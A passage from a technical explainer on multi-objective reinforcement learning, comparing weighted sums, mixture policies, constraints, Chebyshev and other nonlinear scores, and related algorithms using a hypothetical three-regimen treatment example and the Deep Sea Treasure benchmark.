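| 0.5 | 49% | 1% | 49% | 60% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 42% | 17% | 42% | 60% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 29% | 35% | 60% | 53.5% |

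An even mixture of A and C has the same survival and 55% escape, so each of these policies is slightly worse than it needs to be. The bonus rewards variety itself, so some patients get B even though mixtures of A and C dominate it. At α = 10, even a patient who puts all the weight on survival has a 77% chance of surviving, rather than the 80% under A. A smaller α reduces this bias but makes the policy more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

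Lu and colleagues built the bonus into a learning algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning). It trains one neural network that takes the objective weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining it. In tests on the two-state process, a version without the bonus jumped erratically between the corners. With α = 0.1 most of the jumps disappeared, and with α = 0.5 the learned values matched the rounded front almost perfectly.

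They then tested CAPQL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The objectives included moving forward, using little control effort and, for most of the robots, staying in a healthy posture. They trained each method five times and averaged its weighted score over ten randomly chosen sets of weights. CAPQL scored higher than the earlier weight-based methods on all four robots, learned faster and varied less between training runs.

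These results are good evidence that the bonus stabilises learning, but weaker evidence that CAPQL finds the compromises on the edges. A corner policy can also get the highest weighted score, so a high average score doesn't show that a method has found anything between the corners. The weights in the test also stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting. Two of the three rival methods could use only a few fixed settings for each joint, while CAPQL could vary its movements continuously. The third rival could too, and CAPQL still did better and was far more stable.

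Lu and colleagues compared bonus strengths of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8 on Hopper. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final score fell, as expected from the bias. In the main experiments they used 0.2 for Hopper and 0.005 for Humanoid. The designer therefore has one more number to tune, and the right value depends on the task.

CAPQL did less well in a later comparison by Ambadkar and colleagues, who gave each method five million steps of experience on continuous control tasks. On two-objective versions of Humanoid and of Ant, a four-legged robot, it found only one or two Pareto-optimal solutions. Their own method applies the weights later in each training update. On Humanoid, its solutions dominated an area of the graph about 2.4 times as large as CAPQL's. This supports their view that much of the problem comes from training, but it also means that an entropy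 bonus does not reliably fix it.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns results from a given starting state, or averaged over a given mix of starting states. A doctor might instead reject any change that makes things worse for patients in one of the starting states. In the two-state process, the change of policy raises both objectives, from (8.25, 5.25) to (8.9, 5.6), when the process starts in the first state, but lowers the second objective from 3.75 to 3.2 when it starts in the second. Lu and colleagues show that no policy is better than the original from both starting states. The original policy is therefore efficient by this stricter standard, yet no single pair of weights makes it optimal from the first state.

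The theorem also doesn't apply to deterministic policies. If a hospital must give the same treatment to all patients in the same condition, the doctor can choose only A, B or C, and no weights give B the highest weighted sum.

Finally, the theorem assumes that people judge a policy by its average on each objective. A patient might care only about surviving without severe side effects, and the two averages don't determine how often that happens. On A, at most 20% of patients escape severe side effects, so at most 20% can have this outcome. On C, at most 40% survive, so at most 40% can have it. The rate for the mixture that gives A with probability 0.55 and C otherwise therefore can't exceed 29%. On B, the rate could be as high as 50%, if everyone who escapes severe side effects also survives. This patient should then prefer B to the mixture, even though the mixture is better on both averages.

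## The view that mixing policies closes the gap

At the one weight where A and C tie, every mixture of the two ties with them, so weights alone can't select a particular compromise. People who favour mixing therefore have the designer use weights only to find the supported deterministic policies, and then choose how often to use each one. When a patient arrives, the software draws one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy and credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev.

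If a fair coin decides between A and C, on average 60% of patients survive and 55% avoid severe side effects. B's rates are 60% and 50%, so the coin toss dominates B. Any mixture that chooses A with a probability from 1/2 to 4/7 also dominates B. With a lower probability, fewer than 60% survive, and with a higher one, fewer than 50% avoid severe side effects.

### Why the results average

If a mixture follows policy π₁ with probability p₁, π₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its value vector is

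V(mixture) = p₁V(π₁) + p₂V(π₂) + … + pₖV(πₖ)

The draw picks π₁ for a proportion p₁ of the patients. Their average result is V(π₁), because the software treats them exactly as it would if π₁ were the only policy. The same is true of the other policies. The argument doesn't depend on how many steps the treatment has, whether later rewards count for less, or whether the policies remember the past. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes the same identity for problems where the decision maker can't fully observe the state, as when a doctor can't see how far a tumour has spread.

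That paper also defines the degree of a policy as the smallest number of deterministic policies that can be mixed to produce it. The coin toss between A and C has degree 2. With two objectives, degree 2 is enough to reach any point on the front, since each point is either a corner or on a straight line between two corners. With n objectives, degree n is enough.

### Computing a mixture for a target

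The designer first has to find the corners. One run with nearly all the weight on survival gives A, and one with nearly all the weight on side effects gives C. The next run uses 7/11, the weight at which A and C tie. If some policy beats the tied score, it is a new corner, and the designer repeats the test on either side of it. If none does, the two corners are adjacent. B scores less than A and C at that weight, so the search ends after three runs.

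If B offered 56% escape, it would score highest at this weight and the third run would find it. Li and colleagues describe a published method of this kind, Optimistic Linear Support, which at each step tries the weights that could most improve the current list of policies.

The designer then picks the two adjacent corners on either side of the target and solves for the probabilities. Suppose that at least 50% of patients must escape severe side effects, and that survival should be as high as possible. If p is the probability of A, the requirement is

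20p + 90(1 − p) ≥ 50

which gives p ≤ 4/7. Survival is 40 + 40p, so it pays to make p as large as the requirement permits. Giving A with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7 gives 62.9% survival and exactly 50% escape. Of the three regimens on their own, B is the best that meets the requirement, with 60% survival. A designer who can't mix therefore loses 2.9 points of survival.

### Why the corners must be adjacent

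Roijers and colleagues warn in a footnote against mixing corners that are not adjacent, because the line between them runs below the front. If B did offer 56% escape, it would be a corner. An even mixture of A and C would give 60% survival and 55% escape, so B alone would dominate it. For the 50% target, the right mixture would be A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, which would give 63.3% survival instead of the 62.9% from mixing A with C. The difference is small because this B is barely above the line from A to C. If B offered 70% escape, mixing it with A would give 68% survival at the same target, about five points more than mixing A with C.

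With two objectives, the designer can find adjacent corners by sorting the corners by survival. No such ordering identifies them when there are three objectives. Suppose four policies have the value vectors (4, 0, 2), (0, 4, 2), (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 5). Each is best under some weights, so all four are corners. An even mixture of the first two gives (2, 2, 2), but an even mixture of the last two gives (2, 2, 2.5), which dominates the first mixture.

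Li and colleagues' algorithm moves from corner to corner. At each one, it evaluates all the deterministic policies that differ from the corner's policy in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and computes the convex hull of the rest together with the corner itself. It then keeps the faces meeting at the corner that are optimal for some strictly positive weights. In a process with ten states and three treatments, it evaluates only 20 of the 59,049 deterministic policies at each corner.

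### When anyone needs the whole Pareto front

Roijers and colleagues used mixtures to work out which policies software must find before a user can choose. Their answer is a table of cases, divided by whether the user's score is a weighted sum or could be any score that never falls when an objective improves, whether the user accepts randomness in a policy, and whether the software should return one policy or a list. A user needs a list if the score is still unknown during planning, or if people want to see the options before committing.

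If the score is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the user accepts randomized policies. When the weights are known, one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough. When they are unknown, the user needs a set of such policies that includes a best one for every possible choice of weights. Roijers and colleagues call this set a convex coverage set. For the three regimens, it contains A and C.

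If the score may be nonlinear and the user accepts a random choice among policies, the same short list is enough, because mixing its members produces every other result on the front. No policy can do better than these mixtures, because it would have to win under some weights, and for those weights the list already contains a policy that is at least as good. When the score is known, the answer is a single policy, which may be a mixture. For example, suppose the score is the lower of a policy's two percentages. B is the best of the three regimens, with a score of 50, but giving A with probability 5/11 and C with probability 6/11 produces 58.2% survival and 58.2% escape.

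Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a family of scores that give the most weight to whichever objective is doing worst. They too find that stochastic policies can score higher than deterministic ones.

In the remaining cases, the score may be nonlinear and the policy must be deterministic. If the score is known, the user needs only one policy, though its choices may have to change over time. If the score is unknown, the user needs the whole Pareto front, or at least one policy for each value vector on it. This is the only case in the table that requires the front. Roijers and colleagues found this surprising because Pareto optimality is the most common standard for problems with several objectives. They knew of nobody who had pointed it out. The whole table assumes that the user scores a policy's average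 results.

### Drawing once or at every step

The timing of the draw can matter a great deal for a series of treatments, though it doesn't for a single choice of regimen. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) limits mixing to the start of an episode (one complete run of the process) and warns that switching policies partway through will probably lead to erratic and worse behaviour.

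Suppose that A is two cycles of an intensive drug and C is two cycles of a mild one. Patients who get one cycle of each have the drawbacks of both, and only 45% survive and 40% escape side effects. If the doctor tosses a coin once, before the first cycle, to choose between A and C, on average 60% survive and 55% escape side effects, as before. If the doctor tosses again before the second cycle, half the patients get one cycle of each drug, and the averages fall to 52.5% and 47.5%, which is worse than B on both objectives.

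A policy that randomises step by step can still match a mixture if it takes account of what has already happened. Grand-Clément gives a general construction. Suppose that a mixture follows π with some probability and π′ otherwise. After a history h, the matching policy takes action a with probability

λ(h) π(a | h) + (1 − λ(h)) π′(a | h)

where λ(h) is the probability that the initial draw picked π, given the actions so far. In the two-cycle example, a patient who has had one intensive cycle must be on A, so λ is 1 and the second cycle is intensive too. The only chance left is in the first cycle.

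A stationary policy can also achieve the mixture's averages if all the objectives share the same transition probabilities, as the previous section explained, but it may fall short if they don't. One of Grand-Clément's examples shows this, and it can be read as a medical problem. A doctor can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. The first drug cures only the first disease, and the second drug cures only the second. The objectives are the results under each disease. Curing the first disease is worth 1 and curing the second is worth 4, and each month of delay halves the value.

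A stationary policy that picks each drug with probability one half every month achieves 0.67 and 2.67. A mixture that chooses the first drug by a single coin toss and then switches to the other achieves 0.75 and 3. The stationary policy does worse because its choice doesn't depend on which drug has already failed.

### Alternation instead of chance

When the same choice comes up repeatedly, a fixed schedule can take the place of a coin. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. There is one state with three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent must take the same action forever, all three options are Pareto-optimal, and the third lies in a dent like B. Taking it forever earns 1/(1 − γ) on each objective, where γ is the discount factor. Alternating between the first two actions, starting with the first, earns

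( 3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²) )

The first entry is always higher than 1/(1 − γ). The second is higher when 3γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 0.5, so above that threshold alternation beats the third action on both objectives. At γ = 0.9, the third action earns 10 on each objective, while alternation earns 15.8 and 14.2. Choosing between the first two actions with a fair coin toss earns 15 on each, the same total of 30 as alternation.

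The threshold of 0.5 applies only to alternation, and other schedules can work below it. At γ = 0.4, an agent that takes the first action once and the second forever after earns 3 and 2, while the third action earns only 1.67 on each objective. But if γ is below 1/3, no fixed schedule dominates the third action, because rewards on the objective served second are discounted too heavily. A mixture dominates it at any γ, since half the runs start with the first action and half with the second.

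For γ of at least 0.5, a suitable schedule of the first two actions can match any mixture of them exactly. Each step counts for no more than all the later steps together, so the agent can always make up for an early choice.

A patient who gets one regimen once can't alternate between regimens. A hospital could alternate between patients, giving A to every second one, and its average outcomes would match those of the coin toss as long as the order in which patients arrived was unrelated to how ill they were.

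An agent can also use past events in place of a coin toss. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches a state after earning either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and must then choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). The score is the smaller of the two totals. Suppose the two histories are equally likely and the score applies to the average result. Always taking (4, 4) gives an average of (8, 5.5), which scores 5.5, and always taking (0, 5) gives (4, 6.5), which scores 4. An agent that takes (0, 5) after the first history and (4, 4) after the second averages (6, 6), which scores 6. An agent that ignores the history and tosses a fair coin gets the same average.

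Steering uses the past more deliberately, by tracking the rewards so far and switching among deterministic policies to push the average reward towards a target. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, tested two steering algorithms and found that both did substantially better than stationary deterministic policies.

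### Constraints that call for chance

A requirement such as 50% escape turns the treatment problem into a constrained Markov decision process, in which the aim is to maximise one objective while keeping the others above set floors. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example where the best policy has to randomise. An agent starts on the left or on the right. On the left it can stay, which earns (0, 0), or move right, which earns (1, −1). On the right it can only stay, which earns (1, 1). Only the first step counts, and the second objective must average at least 0.

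Suppose that the agent starts on the left three times out of four. These are its options:

| Chance of moving right from the left | First objective | Second objective | Meets the requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |

The best policy moves right with probability 1/3 and earns twice as much as the only deterministic policy that meets the requirement.

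As with the floor on escape in the previous section, turning the requirement into a fixed penalty weight only makes the best policy tie with others. Here every policy ties when the two rewards have equal weight. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that the right weight will solve the problem. He argues that, in general, fixing the weight leaves an ordinary single-reward problem, for which some deterministic policy is optimal. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, then maximising the combined reward can't be enough.

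He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, any strategy does equally well, but only the same mix is safe if the opponent adapts.

Szepesvári's remedy is to let the penalty adapt quickly while the policy changes slowly. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent had to minimize its cost while taking the first action at least half the time. The policy settled on taking that action half the time. With the speeds reversed, it kept swinging between always taking the first action and always taking the second. He remarks that almost all the learning papers that used two speeds had the policy change quickly and the penalty slowly. His own version also oscillated and converged slowly, which worried him in such a simple problem, and he had not seen a complete analysis of it.

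He concludes that constraints limit the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems. No fixed reward for each state and action can express these goals, so the paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps changing the costs.

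Mixing requires little randomisation. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's textbook on constrained processes that, with n constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states. Roijers and colleagues report a related result by Feinberg and Shwartz, whose policies take at most one random action per constraint and are deterministic from some point on. With a single limit on side effects, a doctor would need to leave at most one decision per patient to chance.

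Szepesvári still thinks that randomisation is often too hard to sell, and he doubts that users would be happy with it. But banning it makes the computation harder. If policies may randomise, computers can routinely find the best one that meets the constraints by linear programming, whereas without randomisation even checking whether any policy meets them is NP-hard. Feinberg proved this by showing that such a check could solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some route around a map visits every city exactly once and returns to the start. Each city becomes a state, and the agent earns a reward whenever it leaves the starting city. The constraints require the total reward that the agent would earn by returning there after exactly as many steps as there are cities, so a deterministic policy can meet them only by following such a route.

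## The view that the objectives should be combined nonlinearly

A doctor who won't leave treatment to chance can offer only A, B or C, and no choice of weights leads to B. People who favour nonlinear scores accept both facts and change how the software combines the objectives. Under a weighted sum, a point on survival is always worth the same number of points on avoiding severe side effects, however few patients survive. Under a nonlinear score, that rate can change, so a very poor result on one objective can rule out a regimen that does very well on the other.

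### The Chebyshev score

The score that researchers on multi-objective learning use most often for this purpose is Chebyshev scalarization (some papers spell it Tchebycheff). It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best available result on each objective. For the three regimens, z is (80, 90), with A's survival and C's escape. No regimen achieves both. A policy's shortfall on an objective is the gap between its result and the ideal one, and its score is its largest weighted shortfall:

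score(π) = the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)) over all objectives i

A lower score is better. With a weight of 2/3 on survival and 1/3 on escape, the results in percentage points are:

| Regimen | Weighted shortfall in survival | Weighted shortfall in escape | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| C | 26.7 | 0 | 26.7 |

At a survival weight of 7/11, where the weighted sum ties A and C and puts B last, B wins easily with a Chebyshev score of 14.5, against 25.5 for A and C. For a general weight w on survival, A scores 70(1 − w), C scores 40w, and B scores the larger of 20w and 40(1 − w). B therefore wins when w is between 0.5 and 7/9 (about 0.78). C wins at lower weights and A at higher ones.

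Policies with the same Chebyshev score lie on a right-angled corner, open towards the upper right, rather than on a straight line as with a weighted sum. As the score rises from zero, the corner moves down and to the left from the ideal point, and the first policy it meets is chosen. The corner can enter a dent in the front that a straight line would pass over. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, it moves two points down for each point to the left and meets B first.

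The same method works for any Pareto-optimal policy π. Setting each weight proportional to 1/(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)) makes all of π's weighted shortfalls equal. To match or beat π's score, another policy would then have to be at least as good as π on every objective. Since no policy dominates π, that policy must have the same value vector. So no policy beats π's score, whatever the shape of the front. B's shortfalls are 20 and 40, so its weights are in the ratio 1/20 to 1/40, which gives the 2/3 and 1/3 used above.

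The argument works only if every shortfall is positive, but A has no shortfall in survival. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount to each entry of the ideal point. They proved the result for both deterministic and stochastic policies.

### The small added sum

Because only the largest weighted shortfall counts, a policy can tie with another that dominates it. Suppose regimen F has the same 60% survival as B, but fewer patients escape side effects, only 45%. With a weight of 0.75 on survival, both regimens score 15, which is their weighted shortfall in survival. F is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning no regimen beats it on every objective, but nobody should choose it over B.

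The usual remedy is to add a small multiple, ρ, of the sum of the weighted shortfalls:

score(π) = the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)) + ρ × the sum of all wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π))

With ρ = 0.01, B scores 15.25 and F scores 15.26, so B wins. If all the weights are positive, a policy that dominates another has a smaller sum and its largest shortfall is no larger, so the winner must be Pareto-optimal. If ρ is very large, the sum makes up most of the score, which then behaves like a weighted sum. This is unlikely to be a problem for the three regimens, since some weights still select B at any ρ below 6.

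*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the score. It sets each weight to 1 divided by the range of results on that objective, so that an objective measured on a larger scale doesn't dominate the others. Across the regimens, the range is 40 points for survival and 70 for escape, so their weights are in the ratio 7 to 4, and B wins.

Using an ideal point creates a problem that weighted sums don't have. Suppose a fourth regimen, G, saves 96% of patients but leaves all of them with severe side effects. The ideal point moves to (96, 90). With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, A still scores 23.3, but B now scores 24, C 37.3 and G 30. A therefore ranks ahead of B, although neither regimen has changed and nobody would pick G. A designer can avoid this by fixing the reference point in advance, but then has to justify the point as well as the weights.

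A Chebyshev score also doesn't favour B if the doctor may randomise. Giving A with probability 8/15 and C otherwise scores 12.4, which is better than B's 13.3. The score still helps a doctor who is willing to mix regimens, because it breaks the tie between A and C by selecting a single mixture for each weight, as Qiu and colleagues show with a similar example. Raising the weight on survival from 0.63 to 0.64 increases survival under the best mixture only from 59.7% to 60.2%, without the jump that a weighted sum produces.

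### Floors, thresholds, powers and smoothing

A floor, such as the earlier requirement of 50% escape, may be easier to explain to a patient than a weight. If the doctor maximises survival subject to a floor on escape, a floor of up to 20% selects A, one above 20% and up to 50% selects B, and one above 50% and up to 90% selects C. Floors can also select any Pareto-optimal policy. The designer sets them at that policy's results on all the objectives but one, then maximises the remaining objective. No other policy can meet these floors and do better on that objective, because it would then dominate the Pareto-optimal policy.

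Floors can also leave ties. With a floor of 10% on escape, A ties with regimen E, which has the same 80% survival but only 10% escape. Röpke and colleagues avoid this by putting a floor under every objective and maximising the sum of them all. With floors of 50% on survival and 40% on escape, only B qualifies. The software has to enforce the floors directly, since fixed penalty weights would bring back the weighted sum. Floors also make tiny differences decisive. Raising the escape floor from 50% to 51% replaces B with C and lowers survival by 20 points.

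A related method ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold above which further gains don't count. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, calls this thresholded lexicographic ordering and credits it to Gábor and colleagues. Suppose escape comes first, with a threshold of 50%. The results on escape then count as 20, 50 and 50, so A is eliminated, and B is chosen over C because it does better on survival. Like floors, thresholds can select any Pareto-optimal policy, since the designer can set them at that policy's own results. The two methods differ when no regimen meets the target. None meets a floor of 95% on escape, but a threshold of 95% selects C, which comes closest.

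Power scores lie between the weighted sum and the Chebyshev score. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the Chebyshev score as the extreme member of this family, which mathematicians call Lᵖ metrics. With the weights inside the power, the score for two objectives is

score(π) = [ (w₁d₁)ᵖ + (w₂d₂)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where d₁ and d₂ are the shortfalls. At p = 1 this is a weighted sum of shortfalls, and as p grows it approaches the Chebyshev score. Some weights select B once p is above about 1.11. At p = 2, they run from 0.54 to 0.74.

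The deeper the dent, the larger p has to be. A regimen with 42% survival and 22% escape would be a bad compromise, but neither A nor C dominates it. If it replaced B, p would have to be about 18 before any weights selected it. With finitely many policies, a large enough p allows each Pareto-optimal policy to be selected by some weights, but a designer who doesn't know the front can't tell in advance how large p must be.

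The smoothed Chebyshev score removes the sudden change that occurs when a different objective becomes the one with the largest shortfall. Its formula is

score(π) = μ log of the sum of exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π))/μ )

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. With m objectives, it exceeds the ordinary Chebyshev score by at most μ log m. Every shortfall affects it, so positive weights never select a policy that is only weakly optimal. Qiu and colleagues proved that it reaches every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy at any μ, but for deterministic policies μ has to be small enough. For the regimens, B drops out when μ exceeds about 88 percentage points.

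| Score | Settings that select B | Reaches every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | none | no |
| Chebyshev | survival weight from 0.50 to 0.78 | yes |
| Highest survival with a floor on escape | floor above 20%, up to 50% | yes |
| Threshold on escape, then survival | threshold above 20%, up to 50% | yes |
| Power score, p = 2 | survival weight from 0.54 to 0.74 | only if p is large enough |
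| Smoothed Chebyshev, μ = 5 | survival weight from 0.51 to 0.76 | only if μ is small enough |

### Why the scores do not add up over time

Any of these scores is quick to compute for a single choice among three regimens, but a series of treatments is much harder. Roijers and colleagues' survey has an example in which an agent earns (3, 0) and then (0, 3). Reversing the sign of the Chebyshev score makes higher scores better. With the reference point (3, 3), weights of one half and ρ = 0.01, the total reward, (3, 3), then scores 0. Each reward on its own scores −1.515, so the two scores add up to −3.03.

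Most of that gap arises because the second calculation subtracts the reference point twice, which would also happen with a weighted sum. More seriously, the two calculations can rank agents differently. Suppose a second agent earns (1, 1) twice. Its total of (2, 2) scores −0.51, which is worse than the first agent's 0. But its two rewards score −1.02 each, for a total of −2.04, which is better than the first agent's −3.03. Software that scored each step and added the results would therefore rank the wrong agent higher.

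The Bellman equation fails under a nonlinear score because the best plan depends on past rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example where the score is the product of two objectives. One plan will earn (1, 1) from now on and another will earn (10, 0). On future rewards alone, the first plan scores 1 and the second scores 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second plan scores higher, 100 to 11.

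Their other example is a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. A ride in either one takes one step and earns a point on that neighbourhood's objective, and driving between them takes one step and earns nothing. With three steps left, a taxi that starts in the first neighbourhood can achieve totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The balanced total, (1, 1), lies below the line between the other two, so no choice of weights ranks it highest. To achieve it, the taxi has to give one ride in the first neighbourhood and then leave, so it has to take different actions in the same place.

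A learner that applies a Chebyshev score only to future rewards can miss this plan. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 2) and the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. From the start, (1, 1) scores 0.9, (3, 0) scores 1.1 and (0, 2) scores 1.35, so the balanced plan has the lowest score and is best. After the first ride, the taxi can earn another (2, 0) by staying or (0, 1) by leaving. Without the first ride's reward, these score 1.1 and 1.35, so the learner stays and ends with (3, 0) instead of (1, 1).

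Thresholds have a similar problem. According to Dornheim, the standard methods for learning with thresholds apply only if the process ends after a limited number of steps and rewards for the objectives with thresholds come only at the end. Survival might fit this condition, but side effects that build up from month to month would not.

### Linear programs over occupancy measures

If policies may randomise and the process is known, a designer can avoid the Bellman equation altogether. The value vector is linear in the occupancy measure x, the record of how often each state and action occur together, so the Chebyshev problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable, t:

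minimise t, subject to wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(x)) ≤ t for every objective i

together with the linear conditions that make x a valid occupancy measure. At the solution, t equals the largest weighted shortfall. The small added sum is linear too, so the designer can include it. Floors are even simpler, since each one adds a single linear condition.

For the three regimens, this program returns the mixture of A and C that scores 12.4. To get B, the designer must require that each state use only one action. This adds variables that must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes NP-hard, as it did for floors without randomisation. Röpke and colleagues note that solvers for such mixed programs have still worked well in practice.

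### Adding past reward to the state

Peng and colleagues restore the Bellman equation by treating the reward so far as part of the state. If R is that reward, t the number of steps left out of T, and W the score, the best achievable value is

V(s, R, t) = the maximum over actions a of the average of V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

where the average is over the possible next states s′. At the end, V(s, R, 0) = W(R). The software applies the score only once, to the complete total, and works backwards from there. In the taxi example, having already earned (1, 0) is now part of the taxi's situation, so it can see that leaving is better.

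The price is a much larger set of states. Peng and colleagues limit it by rounding the accumulated rewards down to a grid with spacing α, which gives a running time proportional to

(number of states)² × (number of actions) × (T/α)ᵈ

for d objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five. They proved that a fine enough grid gives a policy within any chosen error of the best, provided that small changes in reward can't cause large changes in the score. A hard floor does not meet that condition. The guarantee applies to the average of the scores of individual runs, which in general differs from the score of the average result.

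They tested the method on a larger version of the taxi problem, with a 15-by-15 grid, 100 steps and two to five queues of passengers. When the score was the geometric mean of the rides given to each queue, the method scored 7.6 with two queues, against 6.4 for the best alternative. With five queues it scored 2.3 against 1.2. A policy with equal fixed weights scored zero throughout.

The method did worse when the score was the number of rides given to the worst-served queue. With two queues it scored 3.0, while a baseline that followed each queue's best policy half the time scored 4.1. An optimal policy would score at least as high as that baseline, so the coarse grid in these tests may have lowered the method's score.

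### Splitting the search into subproblems

A user who has not settled on a score may want to see the whole Pareto front. Röpke and colleagues' Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) finds it by repeatedly checking whether any policy beats a given reference point on every objective. It can do each check by optimising a Chebyshev score measured from that point, or by treating the point's coordinates as minimum values for the objectives.

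For the three regimens, IPRO would first maximise each objective separately and find A and C. Any other Pareto-optimal policy must lie in the rectangle between (40, 20) and (80, 90). A search for a policy better than (40, 20) on both objectives finds B. Policies that B dominates can be ignored, and nothing can dominate B, so only two rectangles remain, one between B and C and the other between A and B. Searches above their lower corners, (40, 50) and (60, 20), find nothing, so the front is complete after five searches.

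IPRO also limits how far an undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy can be from a known one if the user stops early. Before IPRO finds B, every such policy must be within 40 points of A or C on both objectives. Afterwards, the distance to the nearest known regimen is at most 20. To reduce it to 10 or less, IPRO needs at most 4 × 7 − 3 × 6 = 10 questions after the initial runs, according to a general formula. This limit grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

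This guarantee assumes that each search gives a correct answer. For deterministic policies with memory, even one search is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues used neural networks, which can make mistakes. If a later result contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO corrects its record of which regions are empty.

### How much experience learning requires

When the process is unknown, the software has to estimate everything from experience. Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that their algorithm can get within ε of the best Chebyshev score using a number of samples that grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much experience. In each round, the algorithm shifts some weight towards objectives with large weighted shortfalls, then finds the best policy for the new weighted sum. It finally picks one of these policies at random. A second version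 explores once and can then find policies for any number of users with different weights.

Both versions allow randomised policies and use weighted sums internally. Given the three regimens' exact results, the software would produce A or C in every round and never B. Qiu and colleagues leave efficient learning of deterministic policies as an open question.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by many small adjustments. They score a policy's average results with a concave function, so each further gain counts for less. Each adjustment depends on the slope of the score at the true averages, but the slope has to be calculated from estimates, and it can be wrong on average even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the true average is 0.5 and the estimate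 is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Under a logarithmic score the slope at x is 1/x, so the true slope is 2, but the estimated slopes average about 2.08.

Earlier methods of this kind reduced the error by collecting a large batch of runs before every adjustment, and the number of samples grew as 1/ε⁴. Ganesh and Aggarwal's method usually collects a small batch and occasionally a large one, weighting the differences so that the average is as accurate as if every batch had been large. This reduces the growth to 1/ε², so ten times the precision requires roughly 100 times as many samples instead of 10,000 times as many. They also proved that when the score is smooth enough, a standard method achieves the same rate without varying the batch size this way.

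Their proofs require a score whose slope changes gradually. The smoothed Chebyshev score qualifies, but the ordinary one doesn't, because it has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, as they are at B with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. These policies are stochastic too, so the result doesn't help a designer who has to find B itself.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers often test these methods on Deep Sea Treasure, the original version of the submarine game that Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé adapted to remove the dents. The submarine starts in the top left corner of a small grid, each step costs one point on the time objective, and the game ends when it reaches one of the ten treasures. Chance plays no part. These are the usual treasure values and the lengths of the shortest routes:

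| Treasure | Steps | Treasure needed to lie on the line between the two ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

The most distant treasures are worth so much that all eight treasures between the first and last fall below the line joining those two, so a weighted sum selects only the first and last. This shape comes from the numbers the designers chose. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) considers the original game rather simple, with only 60 reachable squares. The game is a good test of whether a method can handle dents in the front, but it doesn't show how common dents are.

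Van Moffaert and colleagues brought the Chebyshev score to reinforcement learning in 2013. Their learner keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective and picks actions by the Chebyshev score of those estimates. With weights in steps of 0.1, it found eight of the ten treasures, while the same learner with weighted sums found two. Both versions were also run with 64 weight settings on a harder task with three objectives, in which a car has to escape from a valley. The Chebyshev version found 38 undominated policies and the weighted-sum version found 25.

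In another test they kept the weights fixed at 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, and the Chebyshev learner still found six different policies. They counted this as an advantage because a user would get more choice from a single setting, but a doctor who chose weights to get regimen B would not want five others as well. The result also suggests that the learner was not reliably finding the best policy for its score, since fixed weights normally have only one.

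### Where Chebyshev learning fails

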